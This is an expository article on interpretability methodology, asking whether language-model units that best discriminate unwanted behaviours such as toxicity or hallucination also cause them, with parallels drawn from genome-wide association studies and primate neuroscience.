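# Do the units that best signal an unwanted behaviour in a language model also cause it?

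## What is a discrimination score, and what does it mean for a unit to cause a behaviour?

Researchers often want to know which of a language model's small components, or units, are responsible for an unwanted behaviour, such as insulting people, inventing facts (hallucination) or agreeing with whatever the user says (sycophancy). A common method is to run the model on examples of the behaviour and on clean examples, record how active each unit is, and rank the units by how well their activity separates the two sets. The measure used for this ranking is called a discrimination score. Researchers then damp or edit the highest-scoring units, or monitor them for early signs of the behaviour.

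A monitor needs only components that reliably accompany the behaviour, but damping and editing need components that help to produce it. If the highest-scoring components merely accompany toxic text, turning them down leaves the toxicity in place. Turning down components also makes the model worse at any other tasks that depend on them.

### Units and features

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers move information from one token to another. They alternate with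 MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, also known as feed-forward layers), which work on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

An MLP layer has a simple structure. Write x for the vector that the layer reads. Unit j multiplies x by its own input weights k_j and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function f, which gives the unit's activation, a_j = f(k_j · x). As Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) show in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, the output of the layer, leaving out constant terms, is then a sum over its units:

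MLP(x) = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + … + a_n w_n

Here w_j is the output vector of unit j. Training fixes k_j and w_j, and only a_j changes from one text to the next. Knittel and Pfister (2026) explain in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* that the input weights determine which patterns in the stream activate the unit, and that the output vector is what the unit writes back. The smaller GPT-2 model that Geva and colleagues examined has 12 layers of 3,072 units, so about 37,000 units write into a stream 768 numbers wide. A discrimination score is calculated from a_j alone, so it does not take into account w_j, which determines what the unit adds to the stream when it is active.

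A unit is one neuron, meaning a single coordinate of a layer's activation, usually in an MLP layer. The literature often uses the term more loosely. In their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) count any single dimension of any component's output. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), whose toxicity score in *Whispering Experts* is the best-known example of the method, count the outputs of every linear layer outside the attention blocks. These include coordinates of the summed MLP output as well as the individual terms a_j. The difference matters because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the residual stream has no preferred set of axes. One could rotate it, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour.

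Many units also respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Researchers who want components that respond more selectively therefore often train a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network, on the model's activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) did this for Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoder maps the activations into a much larger layer and then approximately reconstructs them from it. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activity in the large layer, so that only a few of its entries are active on any given token. Each entry corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space, called a feature. Like a unit, a feature has an activation on every token,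 so researchers can score it and intervene on it in the same ways.

### How the scores work

A unit has one activation per token, but the label "toxic" applies to a whole sentence, so the first step is to reduce the activations to one number per sentence. Suau and colleagues take the unit's highest value over the sentence's tokens, measured before the non-linear function. They do this for 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from a set of labelled Wikipedia comments.

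They then compute the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of toxic sentences with activations above a cut-off against the share of clean sentences above it, as the cut-off moves from high to low. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen toxic sentence activates the unit more than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose a unit has activations of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 on four toxic sentences and 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 on four clean ones. The three highest toxic activations are each higher than all four clean ones, and the toxic activation of 0.2 is higher only than the clean one of 0.1. The toxic sentence therefore has the higher activation in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. A useless unit scores 0.5, a perfect one scores 1, and a unit that is more active on clean text scores below 0.5.

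Suau and colleagues chose AUROC over average precision, a related measure, because AUROC's chance level stays at 0.5 whatever the ratio of clean to toxic sentences. AUROC depends only on the order of the activations. If the 0.9 in the example were 90, the score would still be 0.81, although the unit would add a hundred times as much to the residual stream on that sentence.

Cohen's d does take account of distance. It is the difference between the mean activation on the two sets, divided by their pooled standard deviation. In the example the means are 0.600 and 0.325 and the pooled standard deviation is 0.241, so d is 1.14. If the activations in both sets follow normal distributions with the same variance, one measure converts into the other. The gap between a random toxic sentence and a random clean one is then itself normal. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its standard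 deviation is √2 times that of either set. The chance that the gap is positive is

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A d of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.64, a d of 1 to 0.76 and a d of 2 to 0.92. For the eight sentences above the formula gives 0.79, close to the 0.81 from counting pairs. It will not always come so close, since, as Sajjad and colleagues note, activations do not always follow a normal distribution.

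Both measures score each unit separately, so they measure what statisticians call a marginal association, the link between one variable and an outcome when all other variables are ignored. Sajjad and colleagues list this as a limitation of the whole family of methods, which cannot find groups of units that represent something jointly. For example, suppose a behaviour occurs exactly when one of two units is active and the other is not, and each unit is active half the time, independently of the other. Each unit is then active on half the positive examples and half the clean ones, so each scores 0.5, although the two together predict the behaviour perfectly. Near-copies of a unit also get similar scores, so ten near-copies of a high-scoring unit will take ten places at the top of the list.

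Some methods select units without scoring each one separately. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for units associated with hallucination by fitting one classifier to all the MLP neurons at once, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. Fewer than one neuron in a thousand was selected. A neuron's weight in such a classifier depends on which other neurons are present, so it is not a discrimination score in the sense used here. A neuron with a high AUROC can easily drop out because another neuron already supplies the same information. Gao and colleagues write that their classifier's accuracy demonstrates correlation, and that a causal claim needs an intervention.

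Shi and colleagues draw the same distinction in finer detail, with six levels of claim about a feature. A high AUROC supports the lowest-level claim, that the network's activations statistically encode the property. The fifth level, causal use, requires that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour through the claimed pathway. They do not assume that a feature that meets one level also meets those below it.

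### How researchers change a unit

The causal effect of a unit is the change in the model's behaviour when a researcher directly changes that unit's activation and nothing else. Changing the activation from a_j to b shifts the residual stream by (b − a_j) w_j, and every later layer recomputes from the altered stream. The size of the effect depends on b, and most of the methods differ only in how they choose it.

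Ablation replaces the activation with a value meant to carry no information about the current case, to see what the model loses. Zero ablation sets b to 0, which is easy to do, but a unit's resting value may not be zero, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeats the objection that the zero point is arbitrary. Mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over a set of texts, and resampling ablation uses its activation on another text from the set. These two methods remove only what varies across the set, so if every text is in English, whatever the unit contributes to writing English stays in place.

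Mean and resampling ablation can still give different results. If a unit's activation is 0 on half the texts and 10 on the other half, mean ablation sets it to 5, a value it never takes. Resampling sets it to 0 or 10, and the researcher averages the outcomes over many draws. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes inserting the average activation, as mean ablation does, from averaging the effects of different ablations, as resampling does.

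Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation with its stored value. If the model's scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so the experiment doesn't test which activations carry information about the language or the type of question. The result applies to that contrast and to similar prompts, and a different pair of prompts can pick out different units.

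Steering pushes a unit's activation towards a value that should cause or suppress the behaviour. The researcher may fix the activation at a chosen value, multiply it by a constant, or add a multiple of some direction to the residual stream. Damping is a mild form of steering that multiplies the activation by a number between 0 and 1.

### Four causal claims

The claim "these units cause toxicity" can mean at least four things, and an experiment that supports one of them may be irrelevant to the others.

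A set of units is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears, or becomes clearly rarer, when researchers ablate the set. This result is informative only when compared with a matched random control, in which researchers ablate the same number of randomly chosen units in the same layers. Without that comparison, a fall in toxicity might only mean that the model has stopped producing coherent text.

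A set is sufficient if putting its activations into a run that lacks the behaviour brings the behaviour about. This always depends on the rest of the model working, since it has to turn the activations into words. Neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with two toy circuits in which units A and B feed a third, C. If C needs both inputs, corrupting A breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not bring it back while B remains corrupted, so A is necessary but not sufficient. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A does nothing because B still works, so A is sufficient but not necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version for ablations that edit a model's weights. The effect of patching a component in and the effect of ablating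 it depend on two different quantities, and neither bounds the other without further assumptions. Sufficiency without necessity usually comes from redundancy, where several components can each do the same job.

An intervention is specific if it changes the target behaviour and leaves the model's other behaviour roughly as it was. Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of their hallucination neurons by factors between 0 and 3. As the factor rose, the models generally accepted false premises, followed misleading context, gave sycophantic answers and complied with harmful requests more often. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general over-compliance, of which hallucination is one symptom. They may be right, but even if they are not, "hallucination neurons" is the wrong name for neurons that affect all these behaviours. Measuring only hallucination would not have revealed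 the other effects.

Uniqueness, the claim that no other set of units would do, is much stronger than the other three claims, and researchers seldom test it. Heimersheim and Nanda write that they usually do not claim to have found even the smallest sufficient set. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) removed a single direction for positive and negative sentiment from the activations of three language models. In one of them, Qwen3-8B, the accuracy of a sentiment classifier reading those activations fell by 37.2 percentage points, while removing random directions of matched size did not reduce it. The paper still explicitly does not claim that this direction is the unique cause. This matters in practice because a developer who weakens one sufficient set may leave another in place.

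### The parallel with genome scans

Geneticists have used a similar method for about two decades. A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, collects DNA from many thousands of people and records, at up to millions of positions in the genome, how many copies of a given variant each person carries: none, one or two. It then tests each variant separately to see whether people with more copies have more of some trait, such as height, or a higher rate of some disease, usually after adjusting for ancestry, age and sex. Because so many tests will produce some strong associations by chance, the conventional threshold for a finding is very strict, a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. In the language model case, a text corresponds to a person, a unit to a variant, the unit's activation to the number of copies, and the label "toxic" to the disease. A unit's AUROC or Cohen's d corresponds to a variant's estimated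 effect, and both are marginal associations. Geneticists can rarely edit a variant in a person to see what happens, so they have put great effort into working out what they can and cannot conclude from a list of associations. However, a researcher with access to a model's activations can change any unit and run the same text again within seconds.

### The sentiment neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) did much to establish the practice of reading a language model one unit at a time. The model was an LSTM, an older design than the transformer, which reads text in sequence and keeps a running memory. Here the memory consisted of 4,096 numbers, each of which is a unit. The researchers trained the model to predict the next byte in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, without telling it which reviews were favourable.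 When they then fitted a sentiment classifier to the memory, one unit stood out. Its values on IMDB film reviews formed two clear humps, one for favourable reviews and one for hostile ones. A cut-off on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues inferred from the small gap that the unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the model retained.

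The researchers also set the unit's value while the model wrote. Fixing it at 1 produced favourable reviews, and fixing it at −1 produced hostile ones, though some of the hostile reviews contained approving sentences. The researchers reported sample reviews but no success rate. The samples are still causal evidence, which a classification score cannot provide. They support the claim that setting this one unit was sufficient to shift the tone of that model's text.

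Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, went back to the published model and asked how much a classifier loses without the unit. They trained classifiers on four sets of labelled reviews, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Units given to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
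| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving the unit out lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset, and on the Stanford data accuracy rose slightly. Some other single units came close to matching it. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets gave a better classifier than the sentiment neuron. This shows that information about sentiment was spread widely through the memory, though not that the sentiment neuron was ordinary, since each set had 100 units. A small gap between one unit and all of them, such as the 0.58 points on IMDB, is what one would expect if many units repeat the information in that one, even though it had seemed to rule out such a spread.

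Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the sentiment neuron's column from a classifier's input and retrained the classifier. Their result suggests that the neuron is not the only source of sentiment information. They did not ablate it inside the running model and look at the reviews the model wrote, so whether the model needed the neuron to write a hostile review remains open. Radford and colleagues had not tested that either.

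Researchers nevertheless applied the idea that single units stand for concepts to transformers. Suau and colleagues cite the discovery of the sentiment neuron as the inspiration for their work. They argue that the neurons responsible for toxicity can be identified by how well they distinguish toxic sentences from others. *SGM* (2025) applies the same AUROC score to models that handle images as well as text, and damps every neuron whose score exceeds a threshold.

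## Why can a unit signal a behaviour without causing it?

A discrimination score leaves out a unit's output vector w_j, but the unit's effect on the model's writing depends on that vector and on how later layers use what the unit adds. Training adjusts a unit's input and output weights together, so they are often related, but a unit that responds to insults doesn't necessarily promote them.

### The attribution score

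Let M be a number that measures the behaviour on one text, such as the model's score for an insult as the next token minus its score for a polite alternative. Suppose a researcher replaces the activation a_j with a reference value b, which shifts the residual stream by (b − a_j) w_j. Write g for the gradient of M with respect to the stream, the vector that lists how fast M rises as each number in the stream increases. For a small change, the fall in M is approximately

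(a_j − b) (w_j · g)

This is the unit's attribution score, an estimate of how much the unit adds to the behaviour by having activation a_j instead of b. The factor w_j · g is the rate at which M rises with the unit's activation. It combines what the unit writes with how the rest of the model responds.

*AtP* (2024) uses the same formula to estimate the effect of patching any component of a model. It multiplies the difference between the component's activations on two prompts by the gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every component on a pair of prompts. Patching the MLP units of the smaller GPT-2 one at a time would take about 37,000 runs.

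The estimate assumes that M changes linearly. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces the error to the terms this omits, starting with the curvature of M along the direction of the patch. For example, if M has levelled off at a high value, its gradient is close to zero, but switching the unit off completely might lower M substantially. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2, so measuring a few components exactly can remove much of it.

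The formula also shows how a discrimination score relates to an effect. Take the unit's average activation on clean texts as the reference value, and suppose that w_j · g is about the same on every toxic text. The attribution score, averaged over the toxic texts, is then

d × σ_j × (w_j · g)

where d is Cohen's d and σ_j is the pooled standard deviation of the unit's activations. Cohen's d is only one of the three factors. AUROC contains no information about the other two.

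Consider two invented units whose activations both have a standard deviation of 1:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d | 2 | 0.3 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Output weight (w_j · g) | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Change in M when the toxic–clean difference is removed | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Unit A would rank near the top on most measures and a researcher would probably ignore unit B, but unit B has 15 times the effect on the behaviour. Unit A would need a d of 30 to match it. AUROC would barely reflect the difference, because it is already 0.998 at a d of 4.

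An output weight as small as unit A's is plausible. In a stream 768 numbers wide, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so a vector with no particular relation to g has little effect on M. Trained output vectors are not random, but most serve purposes other than changing M. For example, a unit might detect that two people are quarrelling because this helps the model determine who "he" refers to.

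A unit can also affect a behaviour without signalling it. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 on every text, toxic or clean, and an output weight of 1. Its AUROC is 0.5 because its activation is the same on both kinds of text. Setting it to its clean average changes nothing, but setting it to zero lowers M by about 5. Whether this unit contributes to toxicity therefore depends on the reference value. A unit that the model needs for any fluent sentence could behave this way.

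### Features that respond and features that write

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured separately what activates features of Google's Gemma 2 models and how those features affect the output. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its output direction promotes most, using the matrix that converts the final residual stream into token scores. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. To get its output score, the researchers turned the feature up on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much the highest-ranked token on the list gained in probability and rank.

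The researchers scored 100 random features in each layer. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was practically zero. When the researchers turned it up moderately, the text did not mention anything primary. When they turned it up a long way, the model repeated the word "school", because later layers processed the text as if the previous word had been "primary".

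These results show that the components that respond to something often differ from those that promote it. They do not show how often toxicity rankings fail, because an input score is not an AUROC for a behaviour. Selecting features by output score also improved steering. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, features with output scores of at least 0.1 scored 0.546 in layer 20 of the larger model and 0.470 in layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is relative to the benchmark's original results of 0.191 and 0.140. Their own run without selection scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the selection itself accounts for smaller but still useful gains of 86% and 21%.

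Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found a similar split in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. They had a language model describe what activates each feature and, separately, how turning the feature up changes the output. Features whose activations were easy to describe had effects that were, on average, slightly harder to describe. One feature made the model write words related to reputation, but no simple description covered the texts that activated it. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, report an overlap of only about 12% between the features that best match a classifier for truthfulness and those that drive the same model's answers.

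### Reading toxic text and writing it

Suau and colleagues scored units on comments that people had written and the model only read, but the aim of damping the units is to change what the model writes. Reading and writing are connected because the model predicts the next token in both. After the words "you are a complete", a unit that promotes insults will be active whoever wrote them. Once the insult is on the page, other units respond to it, which helps the model process the rest of the comment. Taking a unit's highest activation over the whole sentence doesn't distinguish between these two cases. A unit that detects insults may, like the "primary" feature, lead the model to write whatever usually follows one, which could be an apology.

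Scoring units on the model's own toxic output can still pick out units that react to toxicity rather than cause it. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so after the first insult many units are active because the insult is already in the input. Scoring activations on the token just before the first toxic word would exclude units that only react to the insult, but not those that respond to a hostile conversation in general.

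Some units may also work against the behaviour. A model trained to answer abuse politely has to recognise abuse, and a unit that does so may lower the scores of insulting replies. Suppose such a unit has a d of 2, like unit A, and an output weight of −0.5. Its AUROC is 0.92, but reducing its activation to the clean average would raise M by 1.0, making the model more toxic. AUROC can't distinguish this unit from one that promotes insults equally strongly, because it doesn't depend on the sign of w_j · g.

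### Shared causes and the chopsticks gene

Toxic and clean texts usually differ in more than toxicity. The toxic ones might be shorter, contain more capital letters or discuss politics more often. A unit that responds to capital letters will then score well as a signal of toxicity. The same happens if the examples of a behaviour come in one prompt format and the clean examples in another. In both cases, a third factor activates the unit and correlates with the behaviour, which statisticians call confounding.

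Geneticists call one form of this problem population stratification. Hamer and Sirota (2000) illustrate it in *Beware the chopsticks gene* with an invented researcher who looks for the genetic basis of eating with chopsticks. He asks several hundred students how often they use chopsticks and tests their DNA. One variant accounts for nearly half of the variation in chopstick use, and he finds the same result at a second university. But the variant belongs to an immune-system gene that has nothing to do with chopsticks. Asians and Caucasians differ in chopstick use for cultural reasons, and the variant is more common in one group than in the other.

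The second university didn't expose the mistake because its students came from the same mixture of groups. Similarly, a high AUROC on held-out comments from the same website shows that the score is repeatable, but the held-out toxic comments will have as many capital letters as the toxic comments in the original set.

Real cases are less obvious. Several studies combined the estimated effects of many genetic variants on height into a single score for each population, and concluded that natural selection had shaped height differences within Europe. Two papers from 2019 repeated the analyses with the UK Biobank, a large and more uniform dataset. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* found that the signs of selection were much weaker or absent. *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* found that scores were extremely sensitive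 to stratification when they included many variants below the usual significance threshold. Methods that damp thousands of units may have a similar problem, since a slight bias in every score can add up.

One remedy is to compare members of the same family. Siblings have the same parents, so ancestry cannot explain why one inherited a variant and another did not. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* makes this comparison in 178,076 people. If one sibling has two copies of a variant and the other has one, the family average is 1.5, and the analysis uses only their deviations of +0.5 and −0.5. In *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*, an ordinary scan found 98 variants associated with height and 26 with educational achievement, but only five and one were still significant after adjustment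 for the parents' genes. Not all of the others were spurious, because the adjusted estimates were also less precise, with standard errors about 38% larger.

For language models, the closest equivalent would be pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour, such as a rude comment and a polite rewording with the same topic, length and layout. The researcher would then compare each unit's activations within each pair. Hamer and Sirota also describe an easier check: testing 15 to 20 random genetic markers for association with the trait. If these markers are also associated with the trait, the groups probably differ in ancestry. A researcher could score a random sample of units in the same way. If most of them separate the two sets of text, the sets probably differ in some broad way.

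Hamer and Sirota note that confounding can also hide a real effect. If the clean examples all came from heated but civil arguments, a unit that responds to anger and promotes insults might score close to 0.5.

Intervening on the unit avoids the problem because it changes the activation but leaves the text, including the capital letters, the same. If the model's output does not change, the unit was not contributing to it.

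### Choice probability

Neuroscientists have debated the same inference, based on the same statistic, since the 1990s. Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996), in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, recorded from single neurons in MT, an area of the visual cortex that responds to motion. Monkeys watched a field of dots, some moving in one direction and the rest at random, and reported the direction by looking at one of two targets. When the motion was weak, a monkey would give different answers to the same stimulus. The researchers sorted a neuron's responses to that stimulus by the monkey's answer and calculated the AUROC between the two groups, which they called the neuron's choice probability. A value above 0.5 means the neuron tended to fire more when the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction, the one to which it responds most.

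The average choice probability over 299 neurons was about 0.55, and the neurons fired about 7% more on trials where the monkey chose their preferred direction. Britten and colleagues argued that the monkeys based their decisions on the combined signals of many such neurons. In one respect choice probability is a stricter measure than the AUROC for toxicity, because it compares responses to the same stimulus, so differences between stimuli cannot account for it.

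Even so, a high choice probability does not show that the decision depends on the neuron. Haefner and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, worked out how choice probabilities depend on the weight that the decision gives to each neuron and on the correlations between neurons. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, use a closely related quantity, the correlation between neuron k's response and the animal's estimate of the stimulus:

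C_k = (Σv)_k / (σ_k √(vᵀΣv))

Here v lists the neurons' weights in the decision, Σ is the covariance matrix of their responses to a fixed stimulus, and σ_k is the standard deviation of neuron k. Suppose two neurons each have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the decision depends only on the first. The formula gives C = 1 for the first neuron and C = 0.8 for the second, even though the second has no influence on the decision. Correlated units cause a similar problem in language models.

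In principle, a researcher who knew all the correlations could calculate the weights from these values. Haefner and colleagues also devised a way to test whether the weights are the best possible for the task without knowing the correlations. In the version that Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues use, if they are, each neuron's choice correlation should equal the animal's discrimination threshold divided by the neuron's own threshold. Neuroscientists need such indirect methods because they cannot look up the weights, whereas in a language model w_j · g can be calculated directly.

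Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared choice probability with the effect of silencing neurons in MT and a second area, LIP. Activity in LIP builds up during a trial as if adding up evidence for the decision. The average choice probability was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. They then injected a drug that temporarily stops neurons from firing. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion by 68.5%, while silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant. The LIP injections had clearly worked, because when the monkeys could look at either of two targets in another task, they chose the one on the affected side less often.

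Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues challenged the result for LIP in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022). They silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue and looked at the first trials after the injection. All four monkeys became less likely to choose the target on the affected side. The bias faded over a few hundred trials, although the neurons remained silent, and in three of the monkeys it also weakened from one session to the next. Jeurissen and colleagues concluded that other parts of the brain had compensated, and that an area can have a causal role even if silencing it seems to do nothing. Katz and colleagues had looked for compensation in their own data and found none.

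LIP therefore probably does contribute to these decisions. But the effect Jeurissen and colleagues found was mainly a bias towards one side. The effects on sensitivity varied from monkey to monkey, whereas sensitivity collapsed when Katz and colleagues silenced MT. A ranking by choice probability would still put LIP well ahead of MT, although the evidence from silencing suggests that MT contributes more.

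The decision may also influence the neuron. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues describe another pair of areas, VIP and MSTd, in monkeys judging which way they are moving. Neurons in VIP predict the choice better, but silencing MSTd impairs performance and silencing VIP does not. Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented*, separated the sensory part of these neurons' activity from the part related to the choice, and found that the sensory part dominated in MSTd and the choice part in VIP. They argue that choice probabilities can come from signals sent back from later stages of processing.

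*Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (Hou, Laamerad and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of such signals. The researchers recorded electrical activity that persists when local neurons stop firing, because much of it reflects input from elsewhere. In one frequency band, choice probability was 0.526 before they silenced the neurons and 0.521 afterwards. Silent neurons cannot influence a decision, so the small signal that remained must have come from outside. In a higher band, choice probability fell from 0.521 to 0.501, which they interpret as a sign that the neurons have a causal role. That inference is weaker, because activity in this band closely follows local firing and might have lost its link with the choice even if the neurons had no causal role.

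Later layers in a transformer cannot send anything back to earlier layers on the same token. Feedback instead happens through the text the model has already written.

### Probes and the counting study

Researchers had a similar problem with probes, classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two early responses. Because a probe can do well by memorising individual words, researchers introduced control tasks, in which every word gets a random label. If a probe does about as well on random labels as on real ones, its accuracy is little evidence that the activations encode the property. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues developed amnesic probing to test whether the model uses the information a probe can read. They used a probe to find the direction that carries the information,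 removed that direction from the activations, and measured how the model's performance changed.

Removing a unit that signals a behaviour sometimes hardly changes the behaviour. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models that process nested brackets. Probes could decode the nesting depth from the activations, but removing the directions the probes found had almost no effect on performance. Performance collapsed when attention to the most recent unclosed bracket was blocked.

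Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between signalling and causing in both directions within one model. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in simple images, and it eventually made no errors. Such a model treats each patch of the image as a token. It also has a separate CLS token, which gathers information from the whole image for the final answer. At each layer, the researchers trained probes to read the total count, from 1 to 10, from single tokens. They also copied tokens between images with different counts to see whether the model's answer would change.

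In the middle layers, probes could not accurately predict the count from the tokens of individual objects. But copying one of these tokens from an image with two objects to the same object in an image with one object changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes on object tokens were more than 90% accurate, but copying the tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes on the CLS token were also more than 90% accurate in the middle layers, although copying it had an effect only in the final layers.

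The pattern held across 20 pairs of images. Object tokens have no effect at the very end partly because a standard vision transformer takes its answer from the CLS token, and no later layer can move information there. The finding for the middle layers also needs some care, because the probe had to identify the exact count out of ten possibilities, while a copied token only had to move the answer in the right direction. With three or four objects, copying tokens often moved the answer only part of the way, so these tokens may carry information about number that is too imprecise for the probe but enough to influence the model. Huang and Chang tested whole tokens, each a vector of 768 numbers, and not single units.

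## How much does picking the highest scorers exaggerate their scores?

Researchers calculate a unit's score from a limited sample of texts, so the score is usually a little too high or too low. These errors roughly cancel out across all units, but not among the highest scorers, because a unit is more likely to reach the top of the list if its score was overestimated. The top scores therefore tend to be too high and to fall when researchers recalculate them on new texts. Geneticists call this the winner's curse.

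### The formula

A genome scan reports a variant only if its estimated effect is far enough from zero. Let μ be the variant's true effect, measured in standard errors (the typical size of the error in the estimate), and let c be the threshold. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the estimates that pass the threshold follow a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with the middle cut out. Their average is

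μ + [φ(μ − c) − φ(μ + c)] / [Φ(μ − c) + Φ(−μ − c)]

where φ is the density of the standard normal and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The denominator is the chance that the estimate passes, which statisticians call the power of the test. Palmer and Pe’er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner’s Curse explains replication variability*, solve this equation for μ to get from a reported effect back to a likely true one.

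The usual genome-wide threshold, a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁸, corresponds to c = 5.45. For a variant with a true effect of 3, φ(−2.45) is 0.0198 and Φ(−2.45) is 0.0071, and the other two terms are negligible. The fraction comes to 2.78, so if this variant passes, its reported effect is on average 5.78, nearly double the true one. Other true effects give these results:

| True effect (standard errors) | Chance of passing | Average reported effect | Reported effect ÷ true effect |
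|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004% | 5.66 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 5.78 | 1.9 |
| 5.45 | 50% | 6.25 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 99.5% | 8.02 | 1.00 |

The exaggeration is severe when power is low and almost disappears when it is high. The first two rows also show that variants with true effects of 1 and 3 look nearly the same once they have passed. *Overcoming the Winner's Curse* (Zöllner and Pritchard, 2007) recounts that Göring and colleagues described this problem in 2001 for linkage scans, an older method that traces how DNA and traits pass through families. Göring and colleagues showed that in low-powered scans the estimated effect at a significant position is almost uncorrelated with the true effect, and concluded that only a large, independent sample could give a useful estimate.

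### How large the exaggeration is in practice

Ioannidis (2008), in *Why Most Discovered True Associations Are Inflated*, simulated studies of a risk factor and kept those with a p-value below 0.05. He measured the effect as an odds ratio, which is 1 when there is no association. When the true odds ratio was 1.25, the median among the significant studies was 1.29 with 1,000 people in each group and 2.73 with 50. The exaggeration occurs only when results are selected by a threshold and the study is too small to pass it reliably.

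Real studies show the same pattern. Zöllner and Pritchard cite a meta-analysis by Lohmueller and colleagues, which covered 301 studies of 25 genetic associations with disease. For 24 of the 25, the first study reported a larger odds ratio than the later ones, although 11 of the associations appeared to be genuine. *The projack* describes a scan of 480,000 variants for association with psoriasis, a skin disease. The scan compared 1,350 patients with 1,400 controls, and a follow-up study had 5,000 of each. For all ten leading variants listed, the odds ratio was closer to 1 in the follow-up. The highest original odds ratio, 2.78, shrank comparatively little.

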